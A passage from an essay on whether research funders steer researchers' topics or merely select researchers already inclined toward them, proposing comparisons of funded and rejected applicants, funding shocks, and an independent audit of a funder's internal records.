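Both groups of applicants moved towards the subject, but the funded group moved 5 points further, an estimate of the grant's direct effect. The gap of about 45 points between applicants and other researchers existed before anyone received money, so selection would explain most of the difference in this example. If the narrowly funded group had instead risen from 20% to 75% while the rejected group stayed at 20%, steering would be the better explanation.

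The comparison would miss some influence. Researchers may adopt a funder's interests years before applying because they know where the jobs are, and rejected applicants may change their subject to improve their chances next time. Sudden changes in funding would help detect this. When a donor leaves a field, as the FTX Future Fund did, researchers who chose the subject only for the money should move to other subjects, while those who had their own reasons should look for another donor.

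Internal documents could settle whether a funder influenced the research question in individual cases. The review by Fabbri and colleagues drew on companies' internal papers because published articles rarely reveal why a sponsor chose a topic. Coefficient Giving must have similar material: applicants' first forms, their full proposals, the plans that were funded and the investigators' notes. An independent researcher with access to a random sample of these records, and permission to publish without the funder's approval, could count how often the research question changed after an investigator commented, and ask the applicants whether they had wanted the change.
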